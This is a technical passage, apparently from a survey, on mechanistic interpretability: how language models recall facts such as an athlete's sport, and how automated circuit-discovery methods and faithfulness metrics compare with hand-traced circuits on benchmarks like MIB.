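The IOI analysis concentrated on attention heads. Factual recall also depends heavily on MLP layers, and Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, described how the two work together. They studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts for each model that it completed correctly. On their account, the athlete prompt would go through three steps:

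1. **Subject enrichment, or fact lookup.** Early MLP layers add many facts about Michael Jordan to the stream at "Jordan", before the model has read what the prompt asks for.
2. **Relation propagation.** Attention carries information about "plays the sport of" to the last token.
3. **Attribute extraction.** Later attention heads at the last token use that information to draw "basketball" from the stream at "Jordan".

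To find the order of the steps, researchers prevented the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens over several adjacent layers. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking the other tokens in earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45 percent. This experiment shows in which layers information moves between tokens, while causal tracing shows where restoring a state brings the answer back.

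To see what the stream at the subject's last token contains, they then converted it into logits as if it had come from the final layer and listed the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For the quarterback Joe Montana, the list at layer 22 of GPT-J included "football", "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". After removing common words, they found that close to half of the 50 tokens in the upper layers also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. When they zeroed ten early MLP layers of GPT-2 XL at a time, this share fell by about 88 percent on average. Doing the same to attention layers lowered it by less than 30 percent.

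To study extraction, researchers converted each attention layer's output at the last token into logits by itself. In GPT-2 XL, the model's final answer ranked first in the output of at least one attention layer for 68 percent of prompts. The same was true of MLP layers for only 31 percent, so attention is the main route but not the only one. Before extraction, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's residual stream, so the attention heads do more than copy the most prominent fact about the subject.

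Some of the knowledge may also be stored in these heads. In 30 percent of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39 percent in GPT-J, the weights of some head linked the subject's name directly to the answer. An edit confined to the lookup layers might leave these links intact. These percentages are rough because Geva and colleagues applied the head's weights to the vectors of single tokens, not to the enriched stream that the head normally receives. They also caution that reading intermediate vectors as words is only approximate, especially in early layers.

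### The athlete prompt in Pythia

In *Fact Finding*, the DeepMind investigation that supplied the athlete prompt, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tested this account more closely on one kind of fact, which sport an athlete plays. They began each prompt with the example "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", which made the model much more likely to answer with a sport. For corrupted prompts, they chose athletes who play a different sport.

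Google DeepMind's team also started from the output. Using path patching, they found a small number of attention heads that directly push the logits towards the right sport. Most of these heads attend to the last token of the athlete's name. The most important is head 20 in layer 16. Several others get much of their signal from this head's output at the name token, and the head depends mainly on MLP layers at the same token.

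If this is right, most of the later network should be unnecessary for choosing between the three sports. The team replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with one small classifier, the probe described earlier, which they made by multiplying the head's weights by the model's output weights for the three sports. They then simplified the earlier layers too. They ran the model on the athlete's name alone, without the rest of the prompt, and replaced all attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages. (Pythia's layers are numbered from 0.)

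| What remains of the model | Accuracy on the athletes |
|---|---|
| Full model | 100% (by selection) |
| Layers 0 to 15, then the probe | 98% |
| Name alone, no attention from layer 2, probe after layer 15 | 94% |
| The same, with the probe after layer 6 | 85% |
| The same, also without MLP layer 1 | 81% |

Removing attention from layer 0 or 1, by contrast, almost entirely prevented the model from finding the sport. These two layers bring "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", and the following MLP layers turn the combination into a sport. For names of two tokens, the team could reduce the first stage to adding two vectors:

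sport = probe(MLP layers 2 to 6(vector for the first name "Michael" + vector for the last name "Jordan"))

The vectors come from two separate tables, so "Jordan" as a first name would have a different vector from "Jordan" as a last name.

### Inside the lookup layers

The team then tried to explain how MLP layers 2 to 6 compute the sport from this sum. They could not do it with a linear function f, because any such function satisfies:

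f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

A linear detector that responds to the two basketball players on the left must therefore also respond to at least one of the mixed names on the right. The layers need something closer to a logical AND, which responds to "Michael" and "Jordan" only when they occur together.

In principle, one neuron can detect the full name "Michael Jordan". If "Michael" and "Jordan" each add 1 to its input, and it subtracts 1 and outputs zero for anything negative, it is active only when both are present. Google DeepMind's researchers tested whether many neurons each do this independently and output all the model's stored facts about the person. If so, the five layers should not depend on one another, but cutting the connections between them damaged the model's answers, especially the connections from layer 2. The same neurons should also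 matter for every fact about Michael Jordan. Across nine facts, however, how much a neuron mattered for one fact was almost uncorrelated with how much it mattered for another, apart from a moderate correlation between two dates. Finally, the neurons that directly feed the extracting head should combine the names themselves, but they typically did only about 23 percent of the combining, and earlier layers did the rest.

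A second hypothesis was that the first layers scramble each full name into a distinctive vector, unrelated to sport, and later layers look that vector up. If so, a probe for the sport should perform at chance in the first layers and improve suddenly later. Its accuracy rose fairly smoothly, which ruled out the strict version of the hypothesis. In a looser version, the early layers scramble the name but already carry some information about the sport. This fitted much of the evidence, but the researchers found it extremely hard to test.

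Researchers found one neuron in layer 5 that responds more strongly to baseball players. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on those players from 0.167 to 0.284. But it also responds to the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External Links" headings, so deleting it would probably affect more than baseball.

The researchers think they mostly failed at the ambitious goal of reverse-engineering these layers. They can say what the block of five MLP layers does for this task, which is enough to choose layers to edit, but they can't say which weights inside it hold a single fact such as Michael Jordan's sport. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, still described the mechanisms of fact storage as unclear, and they took the opposite approach of constructing MLPs to hold chosen facts.

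### Several routes to "basketball"

Even the extraction step has more parts than the account so far suggests. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied it mainly in Pythia 2.8B. They converted each component's output into its own contribution to every logit. They also split each head's contribution according to the tokens it read. Besides the right answer, they looked at other sports and at other facts about the athlete, and found four kinds of contribution:

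- **Subject heads** read the athlete's name and promote facts about the athlete.
- **Relation heads** read "plays the sport of" and promote many sports, whoever the athlete is.
- **Mixed heads** read both and do some of each.
- **MLP layers at the last token** also promote many sports.

Invented numbers show how these can add up:

| Contribution to the logit of | "basketball" | "baseball" | "NBA" |
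|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed heads | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MLP layers at the last token | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The subject heads alone do not separate "basketball" from "NBA", and the relation heads alone do not separate it from the other sport, but the total clearly favours "basketball".

A score based on logit("basketball") − logit("baseball") would assign zero to the relation heads and MLP layers. Yet without them, "basketball" would lead "NBA" by only 5 to 4. Chughtai and colleagues make the same criticism of the IOI analysis. Comparing "Mary" with "John" isolates how the model chooses between the names, but omits how it determines that the next word should be a name.

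The subject heads also promote facts that are irrelevant to the prompt. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", some of them still promote "basketball". Disabling the relation heads might therefore stop the model from giving its usual answer while leaving the sport available at the name token and partly visible in the output.

The traced route also runs in only one direction, from the athlete to the sport. Chughtai and colleagues suggest this helps explain why models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". If so, editing this route may not change the model's answer when the prompt describes the sport and asks for the player.

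### Checking the steps in between

An automated score indicates that a component affects the answer. A traced mechanism also predicts what the stream should contain at a particular token and layer, which researchers can test separately. If the account of the athlete prompt is right, a probe at "Jordan" should detect "basketball" after layer 6 but do much worse before the lookup. The probe should also work on prompts without a question about sport. Replacing the stream at that token with the one for Babe Ruth should change the answer to "baseball".

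A probe shows that the sport is present, but the model might not use it. Patching the whole stream shows that the model uses something at that token, but it also swaps everything else about the athlete. Google DeepMind's team describe combining the two methods by patching only the part of the stream that the probe reads. They prefer to build the probe from the model's weights where possible, because a probe trained on examples can overfit and uses up data they might need for later tests.

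Such checks matter for choosing where to intervene, because a late head that passes on the sport can score higher than the layers that supply it. Guo and colleagues used one such check when editing the sports facts, choosing the layers where a probe's accuracy rose fastest.

### The costs of working by hand

Bayat Makou and colleagues describe manual tracing as slow and difficult to scale. The athlete project took the equivalent of six to seven months of full-time work on one narrow kind of fact, without explaining the lookup. Wang and colleagues omitted some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads because they ran out of time. Software agents may eventually do some of this work, but well-known circuits are a poor test of them because the underlying model may already know the published results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5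 describes the IOI circuit by referring to the published research.

The choice of prompts also limits the results. All 15 IOI templates have much the same structure, and Chughtai and colleagues wrote their small dataset by hand. The DeepMind team kept only athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50 percent. They point out that this kind of selection can include lucky guesses. If the model guessed at random for 1,000 athletes it did not know, about 333 guesses would be right. The 50 percent threshold makes lucky guesses less likely to be included, but they do not claim that it removes them all.

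Researchers set many boundaries by judgement. Wang and colleagues say they chose the eight backup heads arbitrarily, all with effects above 2 percent. Chughtai and colleagues call a head a subject head if it gets more than ten times as much of its contribution from the subject as from the relation. Accuracy kept improving as the DeepMind team added layers, so they could have ended the lookup stage almost anywhere between layers 4 and 15. They chose layer 6 because the gains became smaller around there. That choice would determine whether someone editing the model changes five MLP layers or fourteen.

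A component's role may also hold only for the prompts that suggested it. Researchers first found induction heads helping to predict the next token in a repeated sequence, but in the IOI circuit these heads supply a position. In Pythia, one of the extracting heads matters consistently only for baseball players. The IOI account also has a gap concerning the MLP layers. Disabling any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but disabling all of them made the model unable to do the task, and Wang and colleagues did not investigate why.

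Roles may not carry over to other models either. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads that directly affected the answer did not attend to the two names. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early MLP layers play a key part in storing facts in GPT-based models, but that in Qwen-based models facts are more concentrated in attention. Except for GPT-J, the models traced in detail here have fewer than 3 billion parameters. Before editing the corresponding layers of a different model, researchers would have to check that its lookup happens there.

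## Do automated methods find the circuits that people found?

Researchers first judged automated methods by comparing their results with circuits traced by hand. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on three such circuits from language models, including the IOI circuit. Another, Greater-Than, completes sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. The third comes from a four-layer model and predicts the next variable name in a docstring, the documentation of a Python function.

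ACDC returns edges, whereas the human analysts had mostly described groups of components. Conmy and colleagues therefore had to fill in many edges of the reference circuits themselves, which involved some guesswork. For IOI, they joined every head in one group to every head in the groups it feeds, which gave 1,041 edges. For Greater-Than, connections into the middle attention heads would have made up more than half of the circuit, so they compromised by keeping only those from early MLP layers, for a total of 262 edges.

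### ACDC on Greater-Than and IOI

The 68 edges that ACDC kept on Greater-Than all belong to the reference circuit, and they cover all five of its types of component. Two rates describe such a result:

true positive rate = reference edges kept / all reference edges = 68 / 262 = 26%

false positive rate = other edges kept / all other edges = 0%

ACDC recovered a correct outline of the circuit but left out about three quarters of its edges. On IOI, one run kept nine heads, all among the 26 in the reference circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, overstates these results by crediting ACDC with rediscovering "complete circuits" for both tasks.

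Lowering ACDC's threshold makes it keep more edges, both right and wrong. At a much lower threshold on IOI, ACDC kept 443 edges. The resulting circuit included the heads that lower the right name's logit, but also several heads absent from the human analysis. Even a low false positive rate can mean many wrong edges, because nearly all edges lie outside the circuit. Keeping 1 percent of the roughly 32,000 edges outside the Greater-Than circuit would add more than 300 wrong edges, more than the whole reference circuit contains.

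Conmy and colleagues compared methods across thresholds by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate and measuring the area under the curve. An area of 1 means that some threshold recovers the reference circuit exactly, and a random ranking of the edges would give about 0.5. They also tested subnetwork probing, the learned mask described earlier, and HISP, a gradient-based score that amounts to attribution patching on components.

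| Method and measure | Docstring | Greater-Than | IOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.853 | 0.869 |
| Subnetwork probing, KL divergence | 0.937 | 0.806 | 0.823 |
| HISP, KL divergence | 0.805 | 0.693 | 0.789 |
| ACDC, the task's own measure | 0.972 | 0.461 | 0.589 |
| Subnetwork probing, the task's own measure | 0.942 | 0.812 | 0.707 |
| HISP, the task's own measure | 0.821 | 0.706 | 0.836 |

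ACDC did best on all three tasks when it used the KL divergence, but came last on Greater-Than and IOI when it used the original analysts' measures, such as the logit difference. The 68-edge circuit came from a run with the task's own measure, so it shows ACDC at one good threshold in a setting where it did poorly overall. Replacing activations with zeros instead of corrupted values also lowered ACDC's area on IOI, from 0.869 to 0.539. Someone looking for the circuit behind an unstudied fact would have to choose among these settings without a reference circuit to check against.

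### From overlap to faithfulness

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on the same three circuits. EAP had the larger area on two tasks, and ACDC with the KL divergence did on the third. On IOI, only six edges outside the reference circuit had EAP scores beyond ±0.25, so people had also found most of the highest-scoring edges. Since EAP needs only a few runs of the model, Syed and colleagues concluded that it was the better method overall, though they acknowledged that errors in the human circuits add noise to the comparison.

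*Have Faith in Faithfulness* showed that this kind of comparison can be misleading, because EAP's circuits overlap heavily in components with circuits found by hand but are not always faithful. A circuit can contain many of the right components and still not work if it lacks one essential connection. For example, GPT-2 Small depends on the edge from the input vectors to the first MLP layer when it continues "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. EAP scored this edge too low, and its circuits for the task were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges.

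The researchers then compared the faithfulness of EAP and EAP-IG circuits on six tasks. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. The gap was about 0.1 for small circuits on Greater-Than and at least 0.2 on a factual recall test, where the model had to complete prompts such as "Tirana, the capital of". On IOI, however, both methods levelled off at about 0.6 with the logit difference, while circuits built from actual patching effects quickly passed 0.8, so EAP-IG could still miss edges that direct patching would have found.

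### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, is now the standard comparison. For ordinary models, it scores a circuit by how well the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, so it doesn't need a hand-traced circuit to compare against. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark and reports a competition based on it.

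The circuit part of MIB has four tasks:

- **IOI**, with names and objects in the private test set that do not occur in the public data.
- **Arithmetic**, adding or subtracting numbers of up to two digits.
- **Multiple choice**, with the answer stated in the prompt. For example, the prompt says that a box is brown and then asks for its colour.
- **ARC**, a set of school science questions, divided into easy and challenging ones.

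The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. MIB tests a model on a task only if the model answers at least 75 percent of the questions correctly. None of the four tasks closely resembles the athlete prompt. ARC comes closest because it requires factual knowledge, but the model must also handle the multiple-choice format. MIB includes questions about the countries and languages of cities, but only in a separate track on finding variables inside activations.

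Each method supplies circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1 to 50 percent of the model's edges. MIB calculates the faithfulness of each one as:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is a logit difference, C is the circuit, N is the whole model, and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every edge carries its corrupted value. A faithfulness of 1 matches the model, and a value above 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer more strongly than the model does. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) writes MIB's two scores as integrals over k, the proportion of edges in the circuit:

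CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk, from k = 0 to 1

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk, from k = 0 to 1

CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits that do the task better. CMD, the circuit-model distance, increases with any difference from the model, so 0 is best. Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.8 at every size, and another's have 1.5. The first method gets a CPR of 0.8 and a CMD of 0.2. The second gets a CPR of 1.5 and a CMD of 0.5, so it is better on CPR but worse on CMD.

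A method can get a good CMD even if it does badly on small circuits, because circuits with up to 2 percent of the edges cover only 2 percent of the range of k. Someone choosing a few components to edit would care most about these small circuits.

The table gives MIB scores for Llama-3.1 8B, the model closest in size to those in most editing experiments. Each cell gives CMD first, then CPR. One version of EAP-IG takes its intermediate steps in the model's input vectors, and the other takes them in its activations.

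| Method | IOI | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC easy | ARC challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.74 / – | 0.75 / – | 0.74 / – | 0.74 / – | 0.74 / – |
| EAP | 0.01 / 0.85 | 0.01 / 0.55 | 0.09 / 1.00 | 0.11 / 0.80 | 0.18 / 0.82 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.01 / 2.08 | 0.00 / 0.99 | 0.14 / 1.05 | 0.11 / 1.04 | 0.22 / 0.98 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.01 / 1.60 | 0.00 / 0.98 | 0.13 / 0.79 | 0.30 / 0.71 | 0.37 / 0.63 |

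EAP-IG with steps in the input has the highest CPR in every column. On CMD, plain EAP does as well or better in four of the five columns. EAP-IG has a clearer advantage on some smaller models, such as Qwen, where it lowers CMD on IOI from 0.15 to 0.02.

The best CMD and the best CPR can't always come from the same circuits. On IOI with Gemma, EAP-IG has a CMD of 0.04 and a CPR of 3.20, but circuits with an average faithfulness of 3.20 would be far from matching the model. One likely explanation is that the circuits were built from the edge scores in different ways. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* notes that keeping the edges with the most positive scores gives a circuit that does the task better. However, this method discards edges that matter because they work against the right answer, while keeping the edges with the largest absolute scores includes both kinds.

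### What the shared task improved

In the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. One team, Mondorf and colleagues, averaged the scores of EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and a learned edge mask initialized with EAP-IG's scores. On IOI with GPT-2 Small, this hybrid reached a CPR of 2.43, compared with 2.30 for patching every edge directly. With Qwen, it raised the best CPR from 1.63 to 1.88 on IOI, but only from 1.16 to 1.19 on multiple choice.

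Nikankin and colleagues changed how edges are selected after scoring. Because an edge could help on some prompts and hurt on others, they recalculated EAP-IG scores on repeated samples of the data and dropped edges whose sign kept changing. They also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for positive edges and used an optimizer to choose all the edges together. These changes gave the best or equal best CMD on several tasks, including 0.03 on the easy science questions with Gemma. But on multiple choice with Llama, the CMD was 0.45, worse than plain EAP's 0.09.

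The third team scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. Their method did well on IOI with GPT-2 Small but poorly with Qwen.

Mondorf's team claim the best overall result on the leaderboard in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), but Arad and colleagues, who organized the task, see no clear winner because the best method depends on the metric. The hybrid also has scores for only three of the eleven combinations of task and model, all with the two smallest models. The organizers did not compare running times.

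*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* later used the benchmark to test RelP, a form of attribution that blocks or simplifies some gradients in the backward pass. With Llama-3.1, RelP had the lowest CMD on three tasks and the second lowest on the other two.

These scores measure how well a method selects components and edges, but not whether anyone understands what they do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes working that out as still largely dependent on human analysis.

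### Testing the human circuits on unfavourable prompts

Average faithfulness can hide prompts on which a circuit behaves very differently from the model. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for such prompts for the three circuits that had been used as the ground truth for evaluating ACDC. They ran each circuit on a million pairs of clean and corrupted prompts and measured the KL divergence between its output and the model's. The figures below come from pairs matched as in the original studies. For IOI, for example, both prompts mention the same place and object.

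| Circuit | Average KL divergence | Exceeded by 1 pair in 1,000 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| IOI | 0.59 | 3.85 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 6.06 | 9.97 |

If the model is almost certain of its answer, a divergence of 8.83 means the circuit gives this answer a probability of about 0.00015.

The prompts on which the circuit fails look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and then "Jacob gave a necklace to". The model correctly predicts "Stephen", while the circuit strongly favors "Jacob". Several of the worst IOI prompts involve a necklace or a kiss. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that romantic objects may activate components outside the circuit, but they did not identify any. The dataset has only eight objects, and prompts with a basketball also produced large failures, so romance is at best part of the explanation.

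They also ran a harsher test that paired any clean prompt with any corrupted one, which raised the average divergence for IOI to 5.15. This pairing is debatable because the corrupted prompt now also brings in a different place and object, but the human account of IOI gives neither a role. The Greater-Than circuit held up best. Even on its ten worst pairs in the harsher test, its top answer matched the model's.

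### Statistical tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested the same three circuits, along with an induction circuit from a small model and two circuits built into test models. They used three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the model as the model is to outscore the circuit. The tolerance is 10 percentage points either side of one half.
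- **Independence:** after researchers knock out the circuit, the remaining network's scores should have no statistical relation to the full model's scores.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge should change the score more than removing an edge from a random path that researchers have added to the circuit.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
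| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test is so strict that a circuit fails if it always scores below the model, however small the gap. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test did not detect a problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often it would miss one.

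The failed circuits are still much better than chance. In an easier test, the IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's edges. But many edges in these two circuits seem unnecessary. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the Greater-Than circuit's edges without making it less faithful, and about 20 percent of the IOI circuit's edges with little effect.

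### Reading a match or a mismatch

On Greater-Than, ACDC missed 194 of the 262 reference edges, but these results suggest that roughly 130 of the 262 can be removed. If ACDC missed all of the removable edges, about two thirds of its misses would be reasonable. Nobody seems to have checked how much the two sets overlap.

On the docstring task, ACDC improved on the hand-traced circuit in places. It found one head that the original analysts added only later, and left out two that turned out not to matter on these prompts. The analysts had proposed the hand-traced circuit's 37 edges but could not test them because they had no software for editing single edges. When Conmy and colleagues ran that circuit, its average logit difference was −1.6, compared with 0.48 for the full model, so on average it preferred a wrong variable name. A larger ACDC circuit, with 98 edges, reached 0.32, but one with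 34 edges did about as badly as the hand-traced circuit.

Other mismatches are real errors. For example, under most settings ACDC misses the IOI heads that lower the correct name's logit. Researchers can't tell from the reference circuit which mismatches are errors, so they have to test the disputed edges in the model.

A match is also limited evidence, because ACDC and human analysts can miss the same components. ACDC automates the patching that analysts do, and Conmy and colleagues ran it on the same kinds of prompts. The hand-traced circuits in these tests all come from GPT-2 Small or smaller models, and none involves recalling a fact about a named person. In IOI, for example, both possible answers are already in the prompt.

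The failed independence tests matter especially for unlearning. Knocking out the IOI, Greater-Than or docstring circuit still left some information relevant to the task in the rest of the network. Even if an algorithm reproduced one of these circuits exactly, disabling every edge in it might leave part of the behaviour in place.

Membership in a circuit also doesn't indicate which component to change, and none of these experiments edited any weights. For the athlete prompt, a complete circuit would include both the fact lookup layers and the late extracting heads. An algorithm that matched this circuit perfectly would return both, which would give no reason to edit one rather than the other.

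## How far can a circuit's faithfulness score be trusted?

Because overlap with a hand-traced circuit can mislead, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* recommends comparing circuits by their faithfulness instead, and MIB does this for ordinary models. But a faithfulness score depends on what researchers choose to replace everything outside the circuit with when they measure it.

Two formulas are common. One compares logit differences:

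logit difference recovered = 100 × (average logit difference of the circuit) / (average logit difference of the full model)

As on MIB, a circuit can outperform the full model, and here its score is then above 100 percent. A negative score means that the circuit ranks the wrong answer above the right one. Wang and colleagues' score of 87 percent for the IOI circuit uses this scale.

The other formula uses the KL divergence. If p is the model's probability for a token and q is the circuit's:

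KL faithfulness = − average over prompts of [ sum over all tokens of p × ln(p / q) ]

Because of the minus sign, higher scores are better, and the maximum is 0. Suppose the model gives "basketball" a probability of 0.9 and "baseball" 0.1, while the circuit gives them 0.8 and 0.2. This prompt contributes −0.037 to the average. Unlike the logit difference, this score reflects changes in every token's probability, including tokens unrelated to the task.

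### The same circuit with different scores

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept hand-traced circuits fixed and varied only the test. No two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed used the same procedure. For IOI, Wang and colleagues replaced whole heads outside the circuit with averages and treated each token position separately. The table shows how the score changed when Miller and colleagues altered one part of this procedure at a time.

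| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI score |
|---|---|
| Replace individual edges instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of averages | Lower (clearly so only for whole heads) |
| Ignore the circuit's token positions | Lower |
| Calculate the averages from more prompts | Higher |
| Test only prompts where the repeated name comes first | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

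The test that best matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis replaces edges at specific token positions, and it gave a median score well over 100 percent. In an accompanying post, *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, the researchers say they had to average over only about four prompts to reproduce the published 87 percent. They suspect that averaging over so few prompts pushes the model towards particular wrong names, while averaging over many just removes the information.

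A two-prompt example shows the arithmetic behind the last row of the table. Suppose the model's logit differences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 1.75 / 2.05, or 85 percent. Averaging the percentages for each prompt, 75 and 500, gives 288 percent. In the real data, a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Even the middle half of the prompts could span 50 percentage points, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many single prompts.

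Miller and colleagues also tested the circuit for the athlete prompt. When they replaced everything outside it with activations from an athlete of a different sport, its answer was right 0 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing among the three sports. The replaced parts were supplying the other athlete's sport. When they used average activations instead, the circuit did far better. Miller and colleagues note that this doesn't refute the DeepMind team, who were trying to find where the model looks up the sport and didn't claim to have found the full circuit.

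Sometimes the two replacements define different tasks, and neither is wrong. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its algorithm is known. One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens. Activations from another prompt carry the same positions, so substituting them does no harm and the circuit doesn't need the edge. Substituting zeros erases the positions, so the circuit then needs the edge. Conmy and colleagues had searched with activations from other prompts but judged the results against the circuit required under zero ablation, which made the methods look worse than they were. Once the search and the reference used the same replacement, and all the methods scored edges, ACDC and two other methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

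### When the score prefers the worse circuit

These differences might not matter much if the better of two circuits always scored higher. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether it does. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size, so that neither could win just by keeping more of the model. For each circuit, they calculated the KL faithfulness F on 100 prompts, and a second measure on 100 other prompts:

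Q = share of answers on which the circuit's top choice is the same as the full model's

Q measures how often the circuit agrees with the model, including when the model is wrong. On Greater-Than, Q instead measures how often the circuit predicts a later year. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the lower Q has the higher F.

Geng and colleagues used four tasks in pretrained models, namely IOI, Greater-Than, the docstring task, and predicting the letters of an acronym. These use GPT-2 Small or a four-layer model, and again none tests factual recall. Another ten tasks came from InterpBench, a set of small models trained to contain known circuits. They ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP (a learned mask on edges) 30 times on each task, and required each circuit to be the same size as the reference circuit. The table gives Q in percent for the pretrained models, with the automated results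 averaged over the different circuits each method found.

| Task | Size | Hand-traced | EAP | EAP-IG | ACDC | Edge-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 963 edges | 99.00 | 90.47 | 98.07 | 94.72 | 85.58 |
| Greater-Than | 235 edges | 99.67 | 95.79 | 99.70 | 98.69 | 99.79 |
| Docstring | 24 edges | 34.00 | 27.93 | 34.50 | 35.99 | 37.19 |
| Acronym | 8 heads | 87.67 | 84.26 | 83.00 | 85.50 | 33.12 |

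The hand-traced circuits did best on IOI and acronyms, and about as well as the best automated ones on Greater-Than. On the docstring task, the hand-traced circuit gave the model's answer only about a third of the time. Three of the automated methods did slightly better. 24 edges may be too few for this task. EAP's results varied most on InterpBench. On one task its circuits averaged 25.82 percent, compared with 100 percent for EAP-IG's.

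Geng and colleagues then checked how often F misranked two circuits that the same method had found for the same task. The rates below are for the pretrained models. In the misranked pairs, the circuit that F ranked higher had the lower Q, and the last column shows the average difference.

| Method | Misranked, other prompts' activations | Misranked, averages | Misranked, zeros | Average loss in Q, other prompts' activations |
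|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.82 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.10 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.87 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 1.96 points |

Random guessing would misrank half of the pairs that aren't tied, so F is better than chance when the replacement activations come from other prompts, but it is much less reliable when they are zeros. On InterpBench, misranking rates with other prompts' activations ranged from 2.5 percent for EAP-IG to 16.2 percent for Edge-SP. Changing the formula did not help much. Across all methods on the pretrained models, the misranking rate was 18.0 percent with KL, 16.4 percent with the logit difference, and 17.6 percent with a difference in probabilities.

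Most of the losses with other prompts' activations are small. Each test prompt was run with three different replacements, so on a task with one answer per prompt, Q depends on 300 runs. An average loss of 0.87 to 1.96 points is therefore about three to six runs, and many of these pairs were nearly tied. But over all three kinds of replacement, all three formulas ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 comparisons, and in 144 of these it was at least 5 points worse.

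The misranking does not depend on the search method. Geng and colleagues also made circuits without a search, by swapping parts of each reference circuit for parts outside it. With activations from other prompts, F misranked 4.4 to 7.8 percent of these pairs on the pretrained models. With zeros on Greater-Than, it misranked 53.4 percent, and the circuit it ranked higher was 25.52 points worse on average.

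### Restoring the context

Geng and colleagues argue that faithfulness scores can mislead because of what they call context distortion. A circuit's components read from the residual stream, which also contains contributions from outside the circuit. Replacing those contributions changes the components' input, so they may compute something different from what they compute in the intact model. One circuit may score higher than another because the altered input disrupts it less, even if it reproduces the model's behaviour less well.

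To test this explanation, the researchers selected 100 misranked pairs in which the circuit F ranked higher was at least half a point worse on Q. F misranked each pair on both sets of prompts. The researchers restored the model's own signals on some of the connections outside the circuits, trying up to 50 random selections of connections for each pair. In 96 pairs, at least one selection led F to rank the better circuit higher on both sets of prompts.

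Restoring about 5 percent of the eligible groups of connections, typically those into a single component, reversed the ranking in 60 of the 100 pairs. Fifty of the pairs had been misranked with activations from other prompts, and restoration reversed the ranking in 49 of them. So an activation that occurs naturally in one prompt can still disturb a circuit running on another.

This is good evidence that the replaced signals contribute to these mistakes, but the 96 percent applies only to selected cases. The search also had many chances to succeed, so it would help to know how often the same search overturns a correct ranking. Geng and colleagues present restoration as a way to diagnose the problem, not as a better score, since the restored signals may give the circuit information it could not compute itself.

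### Q has limits too

Q relies on replacing the rest of the model's activations with those from other prompts, so it too distorts the context and doesn't show how a circuit behaves inside the intact model. The high misranking rates with zeros partly measure disagreement between two ways of testing a circuit, since F used zeros and Q did not.

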